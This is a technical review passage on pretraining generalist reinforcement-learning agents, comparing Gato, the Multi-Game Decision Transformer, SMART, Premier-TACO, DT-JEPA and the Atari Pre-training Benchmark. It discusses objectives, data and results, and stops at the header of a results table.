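All of this has to pass through one network, so Reed and colleagues convert everything into a flat sequence of tokens:

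1. Text becomes whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, each standing for a word or part of a word.
2. Images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which a small network turns into vectors.
3. Button presses become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
4. Continuous values, such as joint angles and torques, go through a roughly logarithmic scale into the range from −1 to 1. The program divides this range into 1,024 bins and numbers them from 32,000. A scaled torque of 0.5 becomes token 32,768.

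Within each time step, the observation comes first, then a separator, then the action. This solves the problem of mismatched formats that kept Yang and Nachum's encoders on one body, since a half-cheetah and an ant simply produce sequences of different lengths. The 1.2-billion-parameter transformer then predicts the next token, with a loss that leaves most tokens out:

$$L = -\sum_{l} m_l \log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

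Here $s_l$ is the token at position $l$, and $m_l$ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato is therefore not trained to predict what an action will do. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) describes Gato as a behavioural cloning policy in all control tasks, and instead uses the same architecture to predict dynamics for planning.

Cloning works only if the recorded behaviour is worth copying. Reed and colleagues took their simulated control data from agents at or near the state of the art on each task, and kept only episodes with at least 80% of the expert's return. Gato never receives a reward as input, but rewards were used to train the agents it copied and to select which of their episodes it was trained on.

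Several tasks can share the same body, so Gato also needs context to identify the task. A quarter of its training sequences begin with part of another episode of the same task, and in tests it is prompted with a successful demonstration. But its context holds only 1,024 tokens, and one image can use more than a hundred, which leaves room for fewer than ten steps. In early tests on new environments, prompting with a demonstration made no significant difference.

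Gato reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a model with the same architecture trained only on Atari did so in 44 of 51. These two models were the same size, unlike those in the comparison with Lee and colleagues' specialists. But Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training samples, so its weaker results may come from less training on each game as well as from sharing the network across tasks.

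### Does data from elsewhere help?

To test adaptation, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the pretraining data and fine-tuned on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared four versions of a smaller model with 364 million parameters. One was pretrained on all the pretraining data, one only on other tasks from the same benchmark as the held-out task, one only on text and images, and one had no pretraining.

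The results varied by task. For swinging up a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly task, pretraining on all the data worked best, followed by pretraining on data from the same benchmark. For collecting apples in a 3D maze, data from the same benchmark was enough to get close to the maximum score. Pretraining on only text and images also helped there, perhaps because the maze looks fairly natural. On *Boxing*, an Atari game, the model without pretraining seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

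Few studies from this period separate the benefit of pretraining on related tasks from the benefit of pretraining on unrelated data. In this study, adding unrelated data helped on two of the four tasks, neither of which involves images.

A test on the real robot arm had a more dramatic result. In the pretraining data, the arm always stacked a red block on a blue one. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and added some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, against 0.5% for an agent trained only on the new demonstrations. But Gato's pretraining data already included about 15,000 successful stacks by the real arm and 387,000 in simulation. The test therefore shows that a lot of data on a closely related task helps, but not whether the Atari games and web pages contributed anything.

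### What labels contribute

*Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Xu and Lee, 2022) calls the two systems complementary. Gato covers a wider range of environments, while the Multi-Game Decision Transformer covers a wider range of skill within each game. Skill matters here because the first argument for labels is that they show a model which behaviour is good.

The best evidence for this is that when Lee and colleagues trained the same transformer to predict actions without returns, it did worse than the version with returns in 31 of 41 games. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Transformer as a Foundation Model for Partially Observable Continuous Control*, found the same on five engineering problems. When the recordings came from a mediocre controller, the Decision Transformer did better than cloning on all five. On a helicopter task, it scored 0.53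 and cloning scored −0.72, on a scale where 0 is the mediocre controller's score and 1 is an expert's.

Returns also let a model learn from bad play without imitating it. Lee and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on only the top 10% of trajectories in each game, and it did worse than one trained on all of them. The poorer trajectories evidently helped, though perhaps only by providing more examples of how each game works.

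The second argument is that the pretraining target matches the later use. Liu and colleagues' position paper says that a model needs fine-tuning when its pretraining objective differs significantly from its later use. A model that has learned to predict good actions can act without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on expert recordings from 30 variants of each engineering problem and tested it on variants well outside that range. It scored between 0.60 and 1.27 without any demonstrations, and at least 1.01 after ten. The variants differ only in physical parameters or noise, so this test is much easier than moving to a new game. But an encoder could not have passed the test without demonstrations, because it produces no actions.

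### What labels cost

Expert actions and rewards are both hard to obtain. Liu and colleagues argue that collecting demonstrations from people or trained agents takes too much time and money for most real decisions. In Gato's case, somebody had to solve the control tasks before the model could learn them. Xie and colleagues point out that rewards take expert knowledge to design, and that agents pretrained on one reward can hardly adapt to a different one. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer's transfer to new games shows that pretraining with rewards can be more flexible than this, although it doesn't test a new reward within the same game.

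Reed and colleagues are more optimistic about collecting this data. They argue that a simulator and a good agent can generate huge amounts of high-quality data once they exist, whereas web data is often poor. This is true of games, but a real robot can't produce episodes as easily.

Rewards also differ in scale between games. Lee and colleagues used recordings that limit each reward to between −1 and 1, so a prize of 1,000 points can count the same as a prize of 10. Typical returns still differ from game to game. In *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) point out that the sampling rule favours returns near 100 in every game, although the recorded returns in some games never get that high. In *Amidar*, expert returns cluster around a middle value. Tatematsu and Wachi replaced the rule by counting, for each game, how often episodes with a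 given return came from an expert. They report better play in many games without retraining the model.

Scaled Q-learning had a related problem. Its median score over 40 games was 59.5% with an ordinary squared-error loss and 98.9% with a loss that treats the return as one of a set of categories. The researchers suspect that games with large values dominated the squared-error loss even with rescaled rewards, but they didn't isolate the cause. Reward-free objectives don't have this problem, although other conflicts between tasks can affect them.

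The most serious objection concerns poor data. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* compared both methods on data from full DQN training runs and on data from only the first fifth of each run, when the agents still played badly. The scores are interquartile means over 40 games.

| Recordings | Score of the recordings | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Scaled Q-learning |
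|---|---|---|---|
| Full training runs | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |
| First fifth of each run | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |

Trained on recordings of poor play, the Decision Transformer played worse than the agents it had learned from. Q-learning and the Decision Transformer had the same smaller amount of data, so a shortage of data can't explain the gap between them. A likely explanation is that Q-learning can combine good moments from different games, which is called stitching, while the Decision Transformer mostly can't. Each main experiment was run only once, but a gap of 47 points is unlikely to be chance.

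So the objection that poor data are either copied or discarded applies to Gato and partly to the Decision Transformer, but not to every method that uses rewards. Scaled Q-learning used rewards to play considerably better than the play recorded in its training data. The case for reward-free pretraining is therefore strongest where rewards don't exist or are too hard to obtain. These results give little reason to ignore rewards that the recordings already include. They don't show how much rewards add to a good self-supervised objective, which Sun and colleagues tested more directly in SMART.

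### General agents in 2025 and 2026

Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer are now mainly of historical interest. Reed and colleagues had already suggested that later agents could learn from online video, which is about as easy to collect as text. *OmniActor* (2025), a paper on an agent for both computer screens and robots, describes several successors, including Magma, which trains on video as well as recorded actions. Another successor, GEA, learns to predict actions for robots, games, navigation and computer interfaces through supervised fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning.

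*OmniActor*'s review gives no proportions for text, video and demonstrations. Video is the clearest case of reward-free data in these systems, and it usually also lacks recorded actions. The role of trajectories with actions but no rewards is harder to judge, because a robot demonstration without rewards still counts as a label if someone chose it for showing the task done well.

Text has become more important than it was for Gato. GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on ARC-AGI-3, is a general language model, not a specialised game-playing agent.

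Some agents that operate software are also trained by copying specialists, as Gato was. *SEAgent* (2025) first used reinforcement learning to train one agent on several programs at once, but this agent did worse than agents trained on one program each. *SEAgent* then trained a specialist for each program, had a single model imitate the specialists' successful trajectories, and continued with reinforcement learning on all the programs. The resulting generalist did better than the specialists combined.

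## Reward-free pretraining across bodies and tasks: SMART

Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer each used one transformer for many tasks, but both learned from labels. SMART (Self-supervised Multi-task pretrAining with contRol Transformers), by Sun and colleagues (2023), also uses one transformer but pretrains it without labels. The network learns from camera images and actions recorded on four simulated bodies, then trains further on a small labelled data set from a single task. Sun and colleagues also pretrained the same network on the target task alone, a comparison that Stooke and colleagues had left out of their tests on simulated bodies.

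### The Control Transformer

The network, called the Control Transformer, takes in a trajectory as an alternating sequence of observations and actions:

$$o_t,\, a_t,\, o_{t+1},\, a_{t+1},\, \dots$$

SMART's input is the Decision Transformer's sequence without the return-to-go. A three-layer convolutional network $g$, the observation tokenizer, turns each observation into a vector of 256 numbers, and an action tokenizer does the same for each action. An eight-layer transformer processes up to 30 steps at once and produces an output vector for each observation and action, written $\phi(o_t)$ or $\phi(a_t)$. By the usual formula for transformers, its layers hold about 6 million weights, compared with 200 million in the largest Multi-Game Decision Transformer.

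Each output vector can depend on earlier steps as well as the current image, so the network can infer how the current body responds to actions. A single observation may not show this, as in the example of the two corridors.

Sun and colleagues give two reasons for leaving rewards out of the sequence. A network that takes return-to-go as input is awkward to use for behavioural cloning, because demonstrations often come without rewards. Rewards also vary with the task and the skill of the recorded agent, so a representation that depends on them should degrade more when the data change. Sun and colleagues tested the second claim, as described below.

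The bodies differ in how many numbers make up an action, so SMART projects every action into a larger common space. When the target task has a new action space, the researchers reuse the pretrained image network and transformer but start with an untrained action tokenizer, so the agent has to learn what each motor command means from the fine-tuning data alone. Example commands in the released code also discard the pretrained action weights for the running cheetah, although that example's pretraining data include the same task.

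Observations don't pose this problem, because every task comes from the DeepMind Control Suite and uses the same image format, visual style and physics engine. SMART therefore tests transfer between bodies under fairly favourable conditions.

### Three losses

Pretraining minimises the sum of three losses with equal weights. With squared errors, and linear layers $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ on top of the transformer, they can be written as

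$$L_{\text{forward}} = \sum_t \left\lVert f_1(\phi(o_t), \phi(a_t)) - \bar{g}(o_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{inverse}} = \sum_t \left\lVert f_2(\phi(o_t), \phi(o_{t+1})) - a_t \right\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{masked}} = \sum_{i \in M} \left\lVert f_3(\phi(\tilde{a}_i)) - a_i \right\rVert^2$$

In the forward loss, $\bar{g}$ is a slowly changing copy of the observation tokenizer, like the copies that supply the targets in ATC and SGI. The network predicts the representation of the next observation rather than its pixels.

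The inverse loss needs a change to the transformer. Normally, the output for $o_{t+1}$ can draw on every earlier item, including $a_t$, so the network could copy the action it is meant to predict. Sun and colleagues block the connection between $o_{t+1}$ and $a_t$. This is enough because the other earlier items all come before $a_t$ and have no access to it.

The masked loss, called random masked hindsight control, hides some actions and observations at random and has the network recover the hidden actions. Here $M$ is the set of hidden actions, and $\tilde{a}_i$ marks the place of a missing one. The transformer may use later steps as well as earlier ones, so it solves a planning problem in reverse, working out which actions would have produced a partly known trajectory. The number of hidden items grows during pretraining, from one action and one observation to all 30 actions and half of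 the observations.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner faces a wall ($o_1$) and turns right ($a_1$). It then faces the room ($o_2$) and drives forward ($a_2$), reaches the middle of the room ($o_3$), drives forward again ($a_3$), arrives at a table ($o_4$) and stops ($a_4$). The three losses use this trajectory as follows:

| Loss | The network receives | Hidden | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, at step 2 | $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2$ | everything from $o_3$ on | the representation of $o_3$ |
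| Inverse, at step 2 | $o_1, a_1, o_2, o_3$ | $a_2$ and everything after $o_3$ | $a_2$ |
| Masked, with three items hidden | $o_1, o_2, a_2, o_4, a_4$ | $a_1, o_3, a_3$ | $a_1$ and $a_3$ |

In the last row, the network must infer that the machine kept driving after $a_2$, because one move from $o_2$ would not have brought it to the table. The forward and inverse losses each have three targets on this trajectory, since no observation follows $a_4$.

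A related method predicts a single action from two observations several steps apart. The right action can be ambiguous, because the agent may have taken different routes between them, such as going round either side of a table. Sun and colleagues argue that their masked loss reduces this ambiguity, because some of the observations in between usually remain visible and show which way the agent went.

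They added the masked loss because they expected the other two losses to be insufficient. A network that learns only how one step leads to the next may represent two situations identically even if they differ in ways that matter later. Schwarzer and colleagues had found a more extreme version of this problem on Atari, where representations collapsed with forward prediction alone.

### Tasks, recordings and rivals

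Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Maryland developed SMART. The experiments use ten main tasks, and Microsoft's announcement describes five more.

| Role | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | swinging up a pole on a cart, hopping (hopper), running (half-cheetah), standing and running (walker) |
| New task, familiar body | balancing the pole, standing (hopper), walking (walker) |
| New body | swinging up a pendulum, spinning an object with a finger |
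| Additional tests on new bodies | catching a ball in a cup, turning an object with a finger, swimming (a fish and two snake-like swimmers) |

Each pretraining task has 400,000 recorded steps of random actions and another 400,000 of exploratory play by several reinforcement learning agents at an early stage of training. SMART pretrains on one kind of data or the other, for a total of 2 million steps across all tasks. The exploratory agents were learning from rewards, as in the studies by Schwarzer and by Stooke, so rewards may have influenced their recordings, though not the random ones.

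SMART pretrains without rewards but uses them in fine-tuning, when the network learns from 100,000 steps of one target task without interacting with the environment. Sun and colleagues tried two kinds of fine-tuning. In behavioural cloning, the network copies the actions in the best trajectories that a learning agent produced. In return-conditioned learning, it trains on a random sample of everything that agent did and learns to choose actions for a given return-to-go, as a Decision Transformer does.

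Fine-tuning changes all the weights. Freezing the pretrained weights worked well in relatively simple environments but failed in harder ones. The shared encoder in the ATC experiments stayed frozen throughout, but the Control Transformer is meant to do more than process images.

SMART had four main baselines. The first was the same network without pretraining. The second, CT-single, used the same network and losses but was pretrained only on recordings of the target task. The third was ACL, which Yang and Nachum had developed for single environments. The fourth was a Decision Transformer pretrained on the same recordings as SMART, but with their rewards included.

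### Good recordings and random ones

With both kinds of fine-tuning, pretrained networks started with a higher reward than untrained ones, learned faster and generally reached a higher final reward. Sun and colleagues averaged the results over three random seeds and published most of them as learning curves. The average improvement over training from scratch was roughly 45% to 60% for the model sizes they tried.

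That can still leave an agent far from mastering a task. On hopping, none of the networks scored much above 100 out of a possible 1,000. The researchers deliberately made the problem hard by allowing only 100,000 steps of fine-tuning data.

When pretraining used exploratory recordings, SMART did better than ACL and about as well as the Decision Transformer, which had the advantage of rewards. With random recordings, SMART did significantly better than both, and ACL did no better than training from scratch. Only the return-conditioned tests included the Decision Transformer.

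It makes sense that random recordings hurt the Decision Transformer most, because random play gives a network that predicts the next action almost nothing to learn, apart from a slight tendency of lucky runs to contain useful actions. An inverse model can still learn from random play because each action has visible effects. If all actions are equally likely, the behaviour policy cancels out of the earlier formula for inverse prediction. So when the observation reveals the full state, an inverse model trained on random play learns only about the dynamics.

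Another weakness of random play is that a two-legged walker moving its joints at random soon falls over, so its recordings contain very little walking. The network can learn how the legs respond to motor commands, but little about how they behave in mid-stride, which it has to learn from the fine-tuning data.

The result with random data is SMART's best evidence that pretraining on several bodies can work without any influence from rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues found much smaller gains from random data on Atari, but the two results are hard to compare directly. Schwarzer's agents had to practise with rewards after pretraining, whereas SMART was fine-tuned on data recorded as an agent learned the task.

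### More tasks or just more data?

SMART did better than CT-single on most of the five pretraining tasks and most of the five unseen tasks, even though CT-single had pretrained on recordings of those unseen tasks and SMART had not. Sun and colleagues call the result on unseen tasks surprising and conclude that the network can learn information shared among tasks and domains.

A simpler explanation is that CT-single had less data. The recordings hold 400,000 steps per task, so if CT-single used the standard set for its task, as the description suggests, it had a fifth of SMART's data. The table shows how much data each network would have received in that case for four of the target tasks.

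| Target task | SMART: target task | SMART: other tasks, same body | SMART: other bodies | CT-single: target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 400,000 | 400,000 | 1,200,000 | 400,000 |
| Walker, walking | 0 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 400,000 |
| Hopper, standing | 0 | 400,000 | 1,600,000 | 400,000 |
| Finger, spinning | 0 | 0 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |

The walking task shows the problem most clearly. SMART had no recordings of this task, but it had twice as many steps of the walker's body as CT-single. With random actions, those steps are practically the same kind of data as recordings of the walking task, because the reward doesn't affect what a random agent does. SMART's advantage on walking could come entirely from having more data on the same body.

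Training time may also differ. The released code sets pretraining length in epochs (passes through the data), so if both networks had the same number of epochs, SMART had five times as many updates.

The comparison therefore mixes the effect of diversity with the effect of quantity. Separating them would require pretraining a network on either 2 million steps of the target task or 80,000 steps from each of five tasks. Such tests look feasible because Sun and colleagues have released their recordings for all ten tasks, and the full recordings of each task are about ten times as large as the random ones.

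The distinction doesn't matter for many practical purposes. Someone with 400,000 steps of the target task and 1.6 million steps of other tasks only needs to know whether using all of them helps, and on SMART's pretraining tasks it usually did. On Atari, by contrast, adding three similar games lowered most scores in Schwarzer and colleagues' test. SMART's network had several advantages over the Atari encoder. Two of its five tasks shared a body, all five shared a visual style, and it could use 30 steps of history to infer how a body responds.

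The two new bodies are the more interesting cases because SMART's pretraining data included no recordings of them. SMART worked on both. It also did better than CT-single on most of the five unseen tasks, so it must have done better on at least one task with a familiar body. The published summary of the results gives no separate average for the new bodies, and two tasks with three seeds each would be weak evidence anyway.

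The five additional tests go further, using bodies that Microsoft describes as significantly different from the pretraining ones in appearance and movement. SMART still worked in most cases and matched or beat CT-single on some tasks, but CT-single was generally better. This is evidence against the idea that a large and varied data set can replace recordings of the target. If CT-single again had 400,000 steps, a fifth of the data was enough to generally outperform SMART when it showed the target body.

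Microsoft expects performance to fall as the target task becomes less like the pretraining tasks, so it recommends diverse pretraining data. A more cautious reading is that recordings of the target body are the most useful, and that variety helps mainly when the target body isn't known in advance.

### Removing losses, adding rewards

Sun and colleagues tested how much each loss contributed by removing it, with both exploratory and random recordings. Removing just the forward loss or just the inverse loss lowered performance slightly. Removing both, leaving only the masked loss, lowered it a lot. Removing just the masked loss also lowered it a lot.

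Forward and inverse prediction therefore seem to be partial substitutes for each other, at least when the masked loss is also used. This agrees fairly well with the earlier Atari results. The masked loss trains the network to recover hidden actions, which is a kind of inverse prediction over several steps, and a network that gave every observation the same representation could not do it. The masked loss may therefore keep the representation from collapsing under the forward loss when the inverse loss is missing. It's less clear why forward and inverse prediction together did so much worse than all three losses. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the missing long-term information, but the masked loss also trains the transformer to work with incomplete sequences, and these experiments don't separate the two effects.

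SMART tested the value of rewards by adding two more losses during pretraining on exploratory recordings, one for predicting the immediate reward and one for predicting actions from the return-to-go. It then fine-tuned the network with returns. The added losses did not improve performance in many of the tasks, even though the version with rewards should have had an advantage because it had already been trained on the fine-tuning objective.

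Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens because objectives based on rewards are more sensitive to changes in the data. Another possible explanation is that five losses share the same weights instead of three, and an extra loss can take capacity away from the rest. The five tasks also reward different behaviour, so a network that learns from all their rewards may face conflicts that reward-free losses avoid. The result concerns pretraining data with little skilled play. It is compatible with the finding of Lee and colleagues that returns help when a model has to act directly after pretraining, since SMART always receives labelled data before it acts.

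With exploratory data, the Decision Transformer matched SMART despite having only one loss. Rewards and dynamics losses may therefore provide much the same benefit on such data, so a network with one would gain little from the other. Reward-free pretraining has the practical advantage of also working on random recordings.

Sun and colleagues compared networks with 6, 8 and 10 layers, and vectors of 128, 256 and 512 numbers. Deeper networks generally did better, but performance dropped when the vectors became too long. They suspect that a large representation leaves room for irrelevant information. The drop could also be due to overfitting, because doubling the length of the vectors roughly quadruples the number of weights, while the data stay at 2 million steps. Sun and colleagues add that the best size probably depends on how large and varied the recordings are. All of these networks are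 small compared with Gato, so the results are weak evidence about networks a hundred times larger.

### With a tenth of the demonstrations

In *Premier-TACO is a Few-Shot Policy Learner*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested SMART and other methods with far less fine-tuning data than Sun and colleagues had used. They pretrained models with each method on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, then fine-tuned them on ten others by behavioural cloning. They used 20 expert trajectories for most tasks, a tenth of the earlier number, and 100 for the two hardest. They also pretrained on ten robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and tested on eight new ones, with five expert trajectories each. Two of the researchers had also worked on SMART.

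The scores for the Control Suite are percentages of the expert's reward, and those for MetaWorld are success rates.

| Pretraining | Control Suite, 10 new tasks | MetaWorld, 8 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 43.6 |
| SMART | 42.9 | 53.9 |
| TACO | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| ATC | 52.7 | 51.9 |
| Inverse dynamics prediction | 61.7 | 51.0 |
| SPR | 62.4 | 55.3 |
| TD3+BC (with rewards) | 63.3 | 51.5 |
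| Premier-TACO | 79.0 | 75.8 |

SMART beat training from scratch on eight of the ten Control Suite tasks and five of the eight robot-arm tasks, but its average gain on the Control Suite was small, at 42.4% compared with 36.4%. (These averages, calculated from the per-task scores, differ slightly from those printed in the paper.) Most of the gain came from the five tasks whose body was in the pretraining data, where SMART averaged 38%, compared with 28% from scratch. On the five with a new body, it averaged 47%, compared with 45%. It did worse than training from scratch on both tasks with a four-legged robot, scoring 45% instead of 61% on walking and 28% instead of 45% on running.

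These numbers shouldn't count too heavily against SMART's three pretraining losses. Most of the other methods in the table, and the agent without pretraining, used a small convolutional encoder, while SMART used its transformer. A transformer may need more than 20 demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues describe SMART as requiring many. Inverse prediction, one of the three losses, did far better on the Control Suite with the small encoder than SMART did with all three and the transformer, which suggests that the network was at least part of the problem.

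The comparison also supports the result on rewards. An encoder pretrained with TD3+BC, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that uses rewards, did about as well as encoders pretrained on the same tasks without rewards, using inverse prediction or SPR.

Premier-TACO did best by changing how a contrastive loss chooses its wrong candidates. Given an observation and the next three actions, the network has to identify the observation they lead to. In TACO, the wrong candidates are the other observations in the batch, which come from all the tasks. An encoder can reject most of these by recognising the body, the same shortcut that arises when a batch mixes Atari games. Premier-TACO uses a single wrong candidate from the same episode, within five steps of the right one. Both images show the same body in nearly the same pose, so the encoder has to represent the movement.

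This change raised the average on the Control Suite from 47.5 to 79.0, and Premier-TACO did better than TACO at every batch size tested. The gain is probably not all due to mixing tasks, since harder candidates can also help within one environment, as Stooke and colleagues found in *Breakout*. Still, the gain shows that a weak result from multi-task contrastive pretraining may reflect the choice of candidates more than a lack of shared structure between tasks.

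Premier-TACO's encoder also transferred to new bodies, averaging 81% on the five tasks where SMART reached 47%. Pretraining on random data lowered its scores only slightly on most tasks, which agrees with what Sun and colleagues found for SMART. The table doesn't include an encoder pretrained on the target task alone, so it can't show whether pretraining on six tasks was better than pretraining on one.

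Pretraining on more tasks doesn't guarantee a gain either. In a third test, Zheng and colleagues pretrained agents on 90 tasks from LIBERO, a robot-arm benchmark with human demonstrations. An agent without pretraining succeeded 40% of the time on eight new tasks. Pretraining with SPR lowered this to 35%, and pretraining by cloning the demonstrations left it at 39%. Pretraining with Premier-TACO raised it to 58%.

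### DT-JEPA: new rewards for the same body

DT-JEPA (Ni et al., October 2026) shares SMART's main idea of learning from trajectories without rewards by predicting representations of the future. Unlike SMART, it treats the future as uncertain, and it predicts a longer stretch of it. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a general term for networks that predict a representation of missing data instead of the data themselves.

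One encoder summarises up to 20 past steps in a vector $h_t$. A slowly changing copy of it summarises the next 20 steps in a vector $F_t$, which serves as the target. From $h_t$, a predictor network estimates a normal distribution over possible futures, with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each component:

$$q(F \mid h_t) = \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_t,\, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_t^2)\right), \qquad L_{\text{JEPA}} = -\log q(F_t \mid h_t)$$

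The agent samples one future from this distribution and uses it to rescale and shift the internal features of a Decision Transformer, which then predicts the action. This predicted future replaces the return-to-go. Ni and colleagues argue that it is more informative, since two very different trajectories can have the same return. The full pretraining loss is the error in the predicted action plus a multiple of $L_{\text{JEPA}}$.

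Predicting a distribution helps when several futures are possible. If half the recorded futures lie at +1 and half at −1, a network that predicts a single value will predict 0. The best normal distribution also has its mean at 0, but its standard deviation of 1 shows that the future is uncertain. A normal distribution still can't represent two separate outcomes, and about 38% of its samples fall within half a unit of 0, where there are no recorded futures. In practice, the encoder may arrange its representations so that this matters less.

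The loss also has a potential problem with collapse. Ni and colleagues derive it from a lower bound on the information that the history carries about the future:

$$I(\tau_{\ge t};\, h_t) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(F_t \mid h_t)\right] + \mathcal{H}(F_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(F_t)$ is the entropy of the future representations, which measures how varied they are. The researchers leave it out of the loss because the target encoder changes slowly, but this term would penalise collapse, where every future gets the same representation. Without it, if $F_t$ is constant, the predictor can match it exactly and keep shrinking $\sigma_t$, lowering each component's loss by about 2.3 for every tenfold reduction. Training the network to predict actions at the same time may prevent this. In a test on the walker, different sampled futures led to clearly different actions from the same history, so the representation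 had not collapsed completely there.

To learn a new task, the agent acts in the environment and collects rewards. Two critic networks learn to estimate future reward. The agent trains on its better trajectories and also favours actions for which the critics estimate high future reward.

Ni and colleagues tested this on the hopper, walker, half-cheetah and ant from D4RL, with three "unseen" tasks for each: running forwards, running backwards and jumping. Only the reward changes. The body, the dynamics, the observations, the actions and the conditions for ending an episode all stay the same. For the walker, the reward for jumping is

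$$r = -|v_x| - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2 + 10\,(z - z_{\text{init}}),$$

where $v_x$ is the horizontal speed and $z$ the height of the torso, so raising the torso by 20 centimetres without moving sideways earns about 2 points per step.

Running forwards is hardly a new task. Pretraining did not use its reward, but the agents that produced the D4RL recordings had learned to run forwards. Backwards running and jumping are better tests, although the published averages combine all three. (The printed reward for the half-cheetah's backwards task also gives the same payment for standing still as for running backwards, apart from a penalty for effort. This is probably a slip.)

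Averaged over the four bodies, the results on these tasks were:

| Method | Normalised return |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer with return-to-go | 66.6 |
| Decision Transformer with a single predicted future | 75.8 |
| PDT, an earlier reward-free method | 76.0 |
| PDT with DT-JEPA's critics and conditioning | 79.5 |
| DT-JEPA without critics | 80.4 |
| DT-JEPA with most pretrained weights frozen | 81.4 |
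| DT-JEPA | 87.3 |

During pretraining, PDT (the Pretrained Decision Transformer) also learns without rewards, but it conditions its actions on an encoding of the future that actually followed. Giving PDT the same critics as DT-JEPA closed only part of the gap between them, so DT-JEPA's predicted futures probably contribute to its score. The critics account for about 7 points of that score, but they learn from rewards during fine-tuning, so these points do not come from reward-free pretraining.

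On the ordinary D4RL tasks, DT-JEPA scored highest on 10 of 12 locomotion data sets and 5 of 7 mazes. Two of the maze wins were by 0.2 points or less, well within the variation between seeds.

Ni and colleagues describe their recordings as multi-task, but they seem to have pretrained a separate model for each body. The walker agent, for example, learned from "the corresponding offline dataset". Separate models would also fit the difference in observation size between bodies, since the hopper's observation has 11 numbers and the ant's has 111. If the models were separate, the test resembles the one Mazoure and colleagues ran in NetHack, where one encoder served seven rewards in the same game. Such a test supports the claim that reward-free pretraining can prepare an agent for new goals, but it provides no evidence that recordings of one body help with another.

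## Which objectives carry over to unfamiliar games: the Atari Pre-training Benchmark

Zheng and colleagues compared SMART with other methods, but the methods differed in their networks as well as their objectives. Finding out which objective transfers best requires using the same network and recordings for each one. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper by Donghu Kim, Hojoon Lee and colleagues, does this for twelve objectives on Atari. Their test, the Atari Pre-training Benchmark (Atari-PB), measures how well each pretrained encoder works in games with three levels of similarity to the training games.

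### Fifty familiar games and fifteen new ones

The recordings come from the public collection of DQN training runs that Schwarzer and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also used. For each of 50 games, the researchers took 10,000 steps from each of the first ten checkpoints of two runs. That makes 200,000 steps per game and 10 million in total. They then tested the encoders on three groups of games:

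- **Familiar:** the same 50 games. Most are mazes, shooting games, or games about tracking a moving object.
- **Near:** ten other games of the same genres, with new graphics and new rewards. *Assault*, for example, is a shooting game much like *Space Invaders*.
- **Far:** five games with different mechanics, namely *Basic Math*, *Human Cannonball*, *Klax* (stacking tiles by colour), *Othello* and *Surround* (avoiding trails).

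The network has three parts. The first, a 50-layer image network called ResNet-50, turns four consecutive greyscale frames into a grid of features. It is far larger than the encoder in Stooke and colleagues' eight-game test. A "neck" then compresses the grid into 512 numbers, and a "head" turns these into the output the objective requires. After pretraining, the researchers froze the ResNet and trained a new neck and head for each game separately, either by copying 50,000 frames of expert play or by letting the agent practise for 50,000 steps with Rainbow.

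Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a reference agent gets 100, and the researchers averaged them across games and three random seeds using the interquartile mean. The reference is a DQN agent for the familiar and near games, but a Rainbow agent trained for only 2 million steps for the far games. Scores are therefore comparable only within a group, and a 50 on the far games doesn't indicate better play than a 20 on the near games.

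### Four kinds of data

Donghu Kim and colleagues sort the objectives by the data they need:

- **Images.** CURL matches two randomly altered copies of the same image. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides 90% of the feature grid and reconstructs the picture. Both should make the network represent objects and their positions.
- **Videos.** ATC matches an observation with one from three steps later. SiamMAE reconstructs a later frame, 95% of it hidden, with the help of the current one. A simplified version of R3M, a method from robotics, adds a harder wrong candidate to ATC. All three should make the network represent movement.
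- **Demonstrations.** These are observations with actions, whether the play is good or bad. The objectives are next-action prediction (behavioural cloning), forward prediction with a contrastive version of SPR, inverse dynamics prediction, and the sum of the last two. The researchers expect them to single out what the player controls.
- **Trajectories.** These also include rewards. The objectives are the Decision Transformer and two versions of CQL, one with a squared-error loss (CQL-M) and one with a categorical loss (CQL-D). They should make the network represent which situations and actions pay off.

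The difference between ATC and the R3M version is a single term. If $y_t$ is the prediction from the current observation and $q$ stands for the codes of candidate observations, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{y_t \cdot q_{t+3}}}{e^{y_t \cdot q_{t+3}} + e^{y_t \cdot q_{t+6}} + \sum_{q'} e^{y_t \cdot q'}},$$

where the sum runs over observations from elsewhere in the batch. ATC lacks the middle term of the denominator. With it, the network also has to tell three steps ahead from six steps ahead in the same recording, so recognising the game isn't enough.

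The image and video categories overlap slightly, because every input is a stack of four frames. Even the image methods, CURL and the masked autoencoder, therefore receive a little information about movement.

### Scores by objective and distance

The first three columns of scores are for copying expert play, and the last three are for practice. The sum of forward and inverse prediction is missing because it isn't in the paper's tables.

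| Data | Objective | Copying: familiar | Copying: near | Copying: far | Practice: familiar | Practice: near | Practice: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
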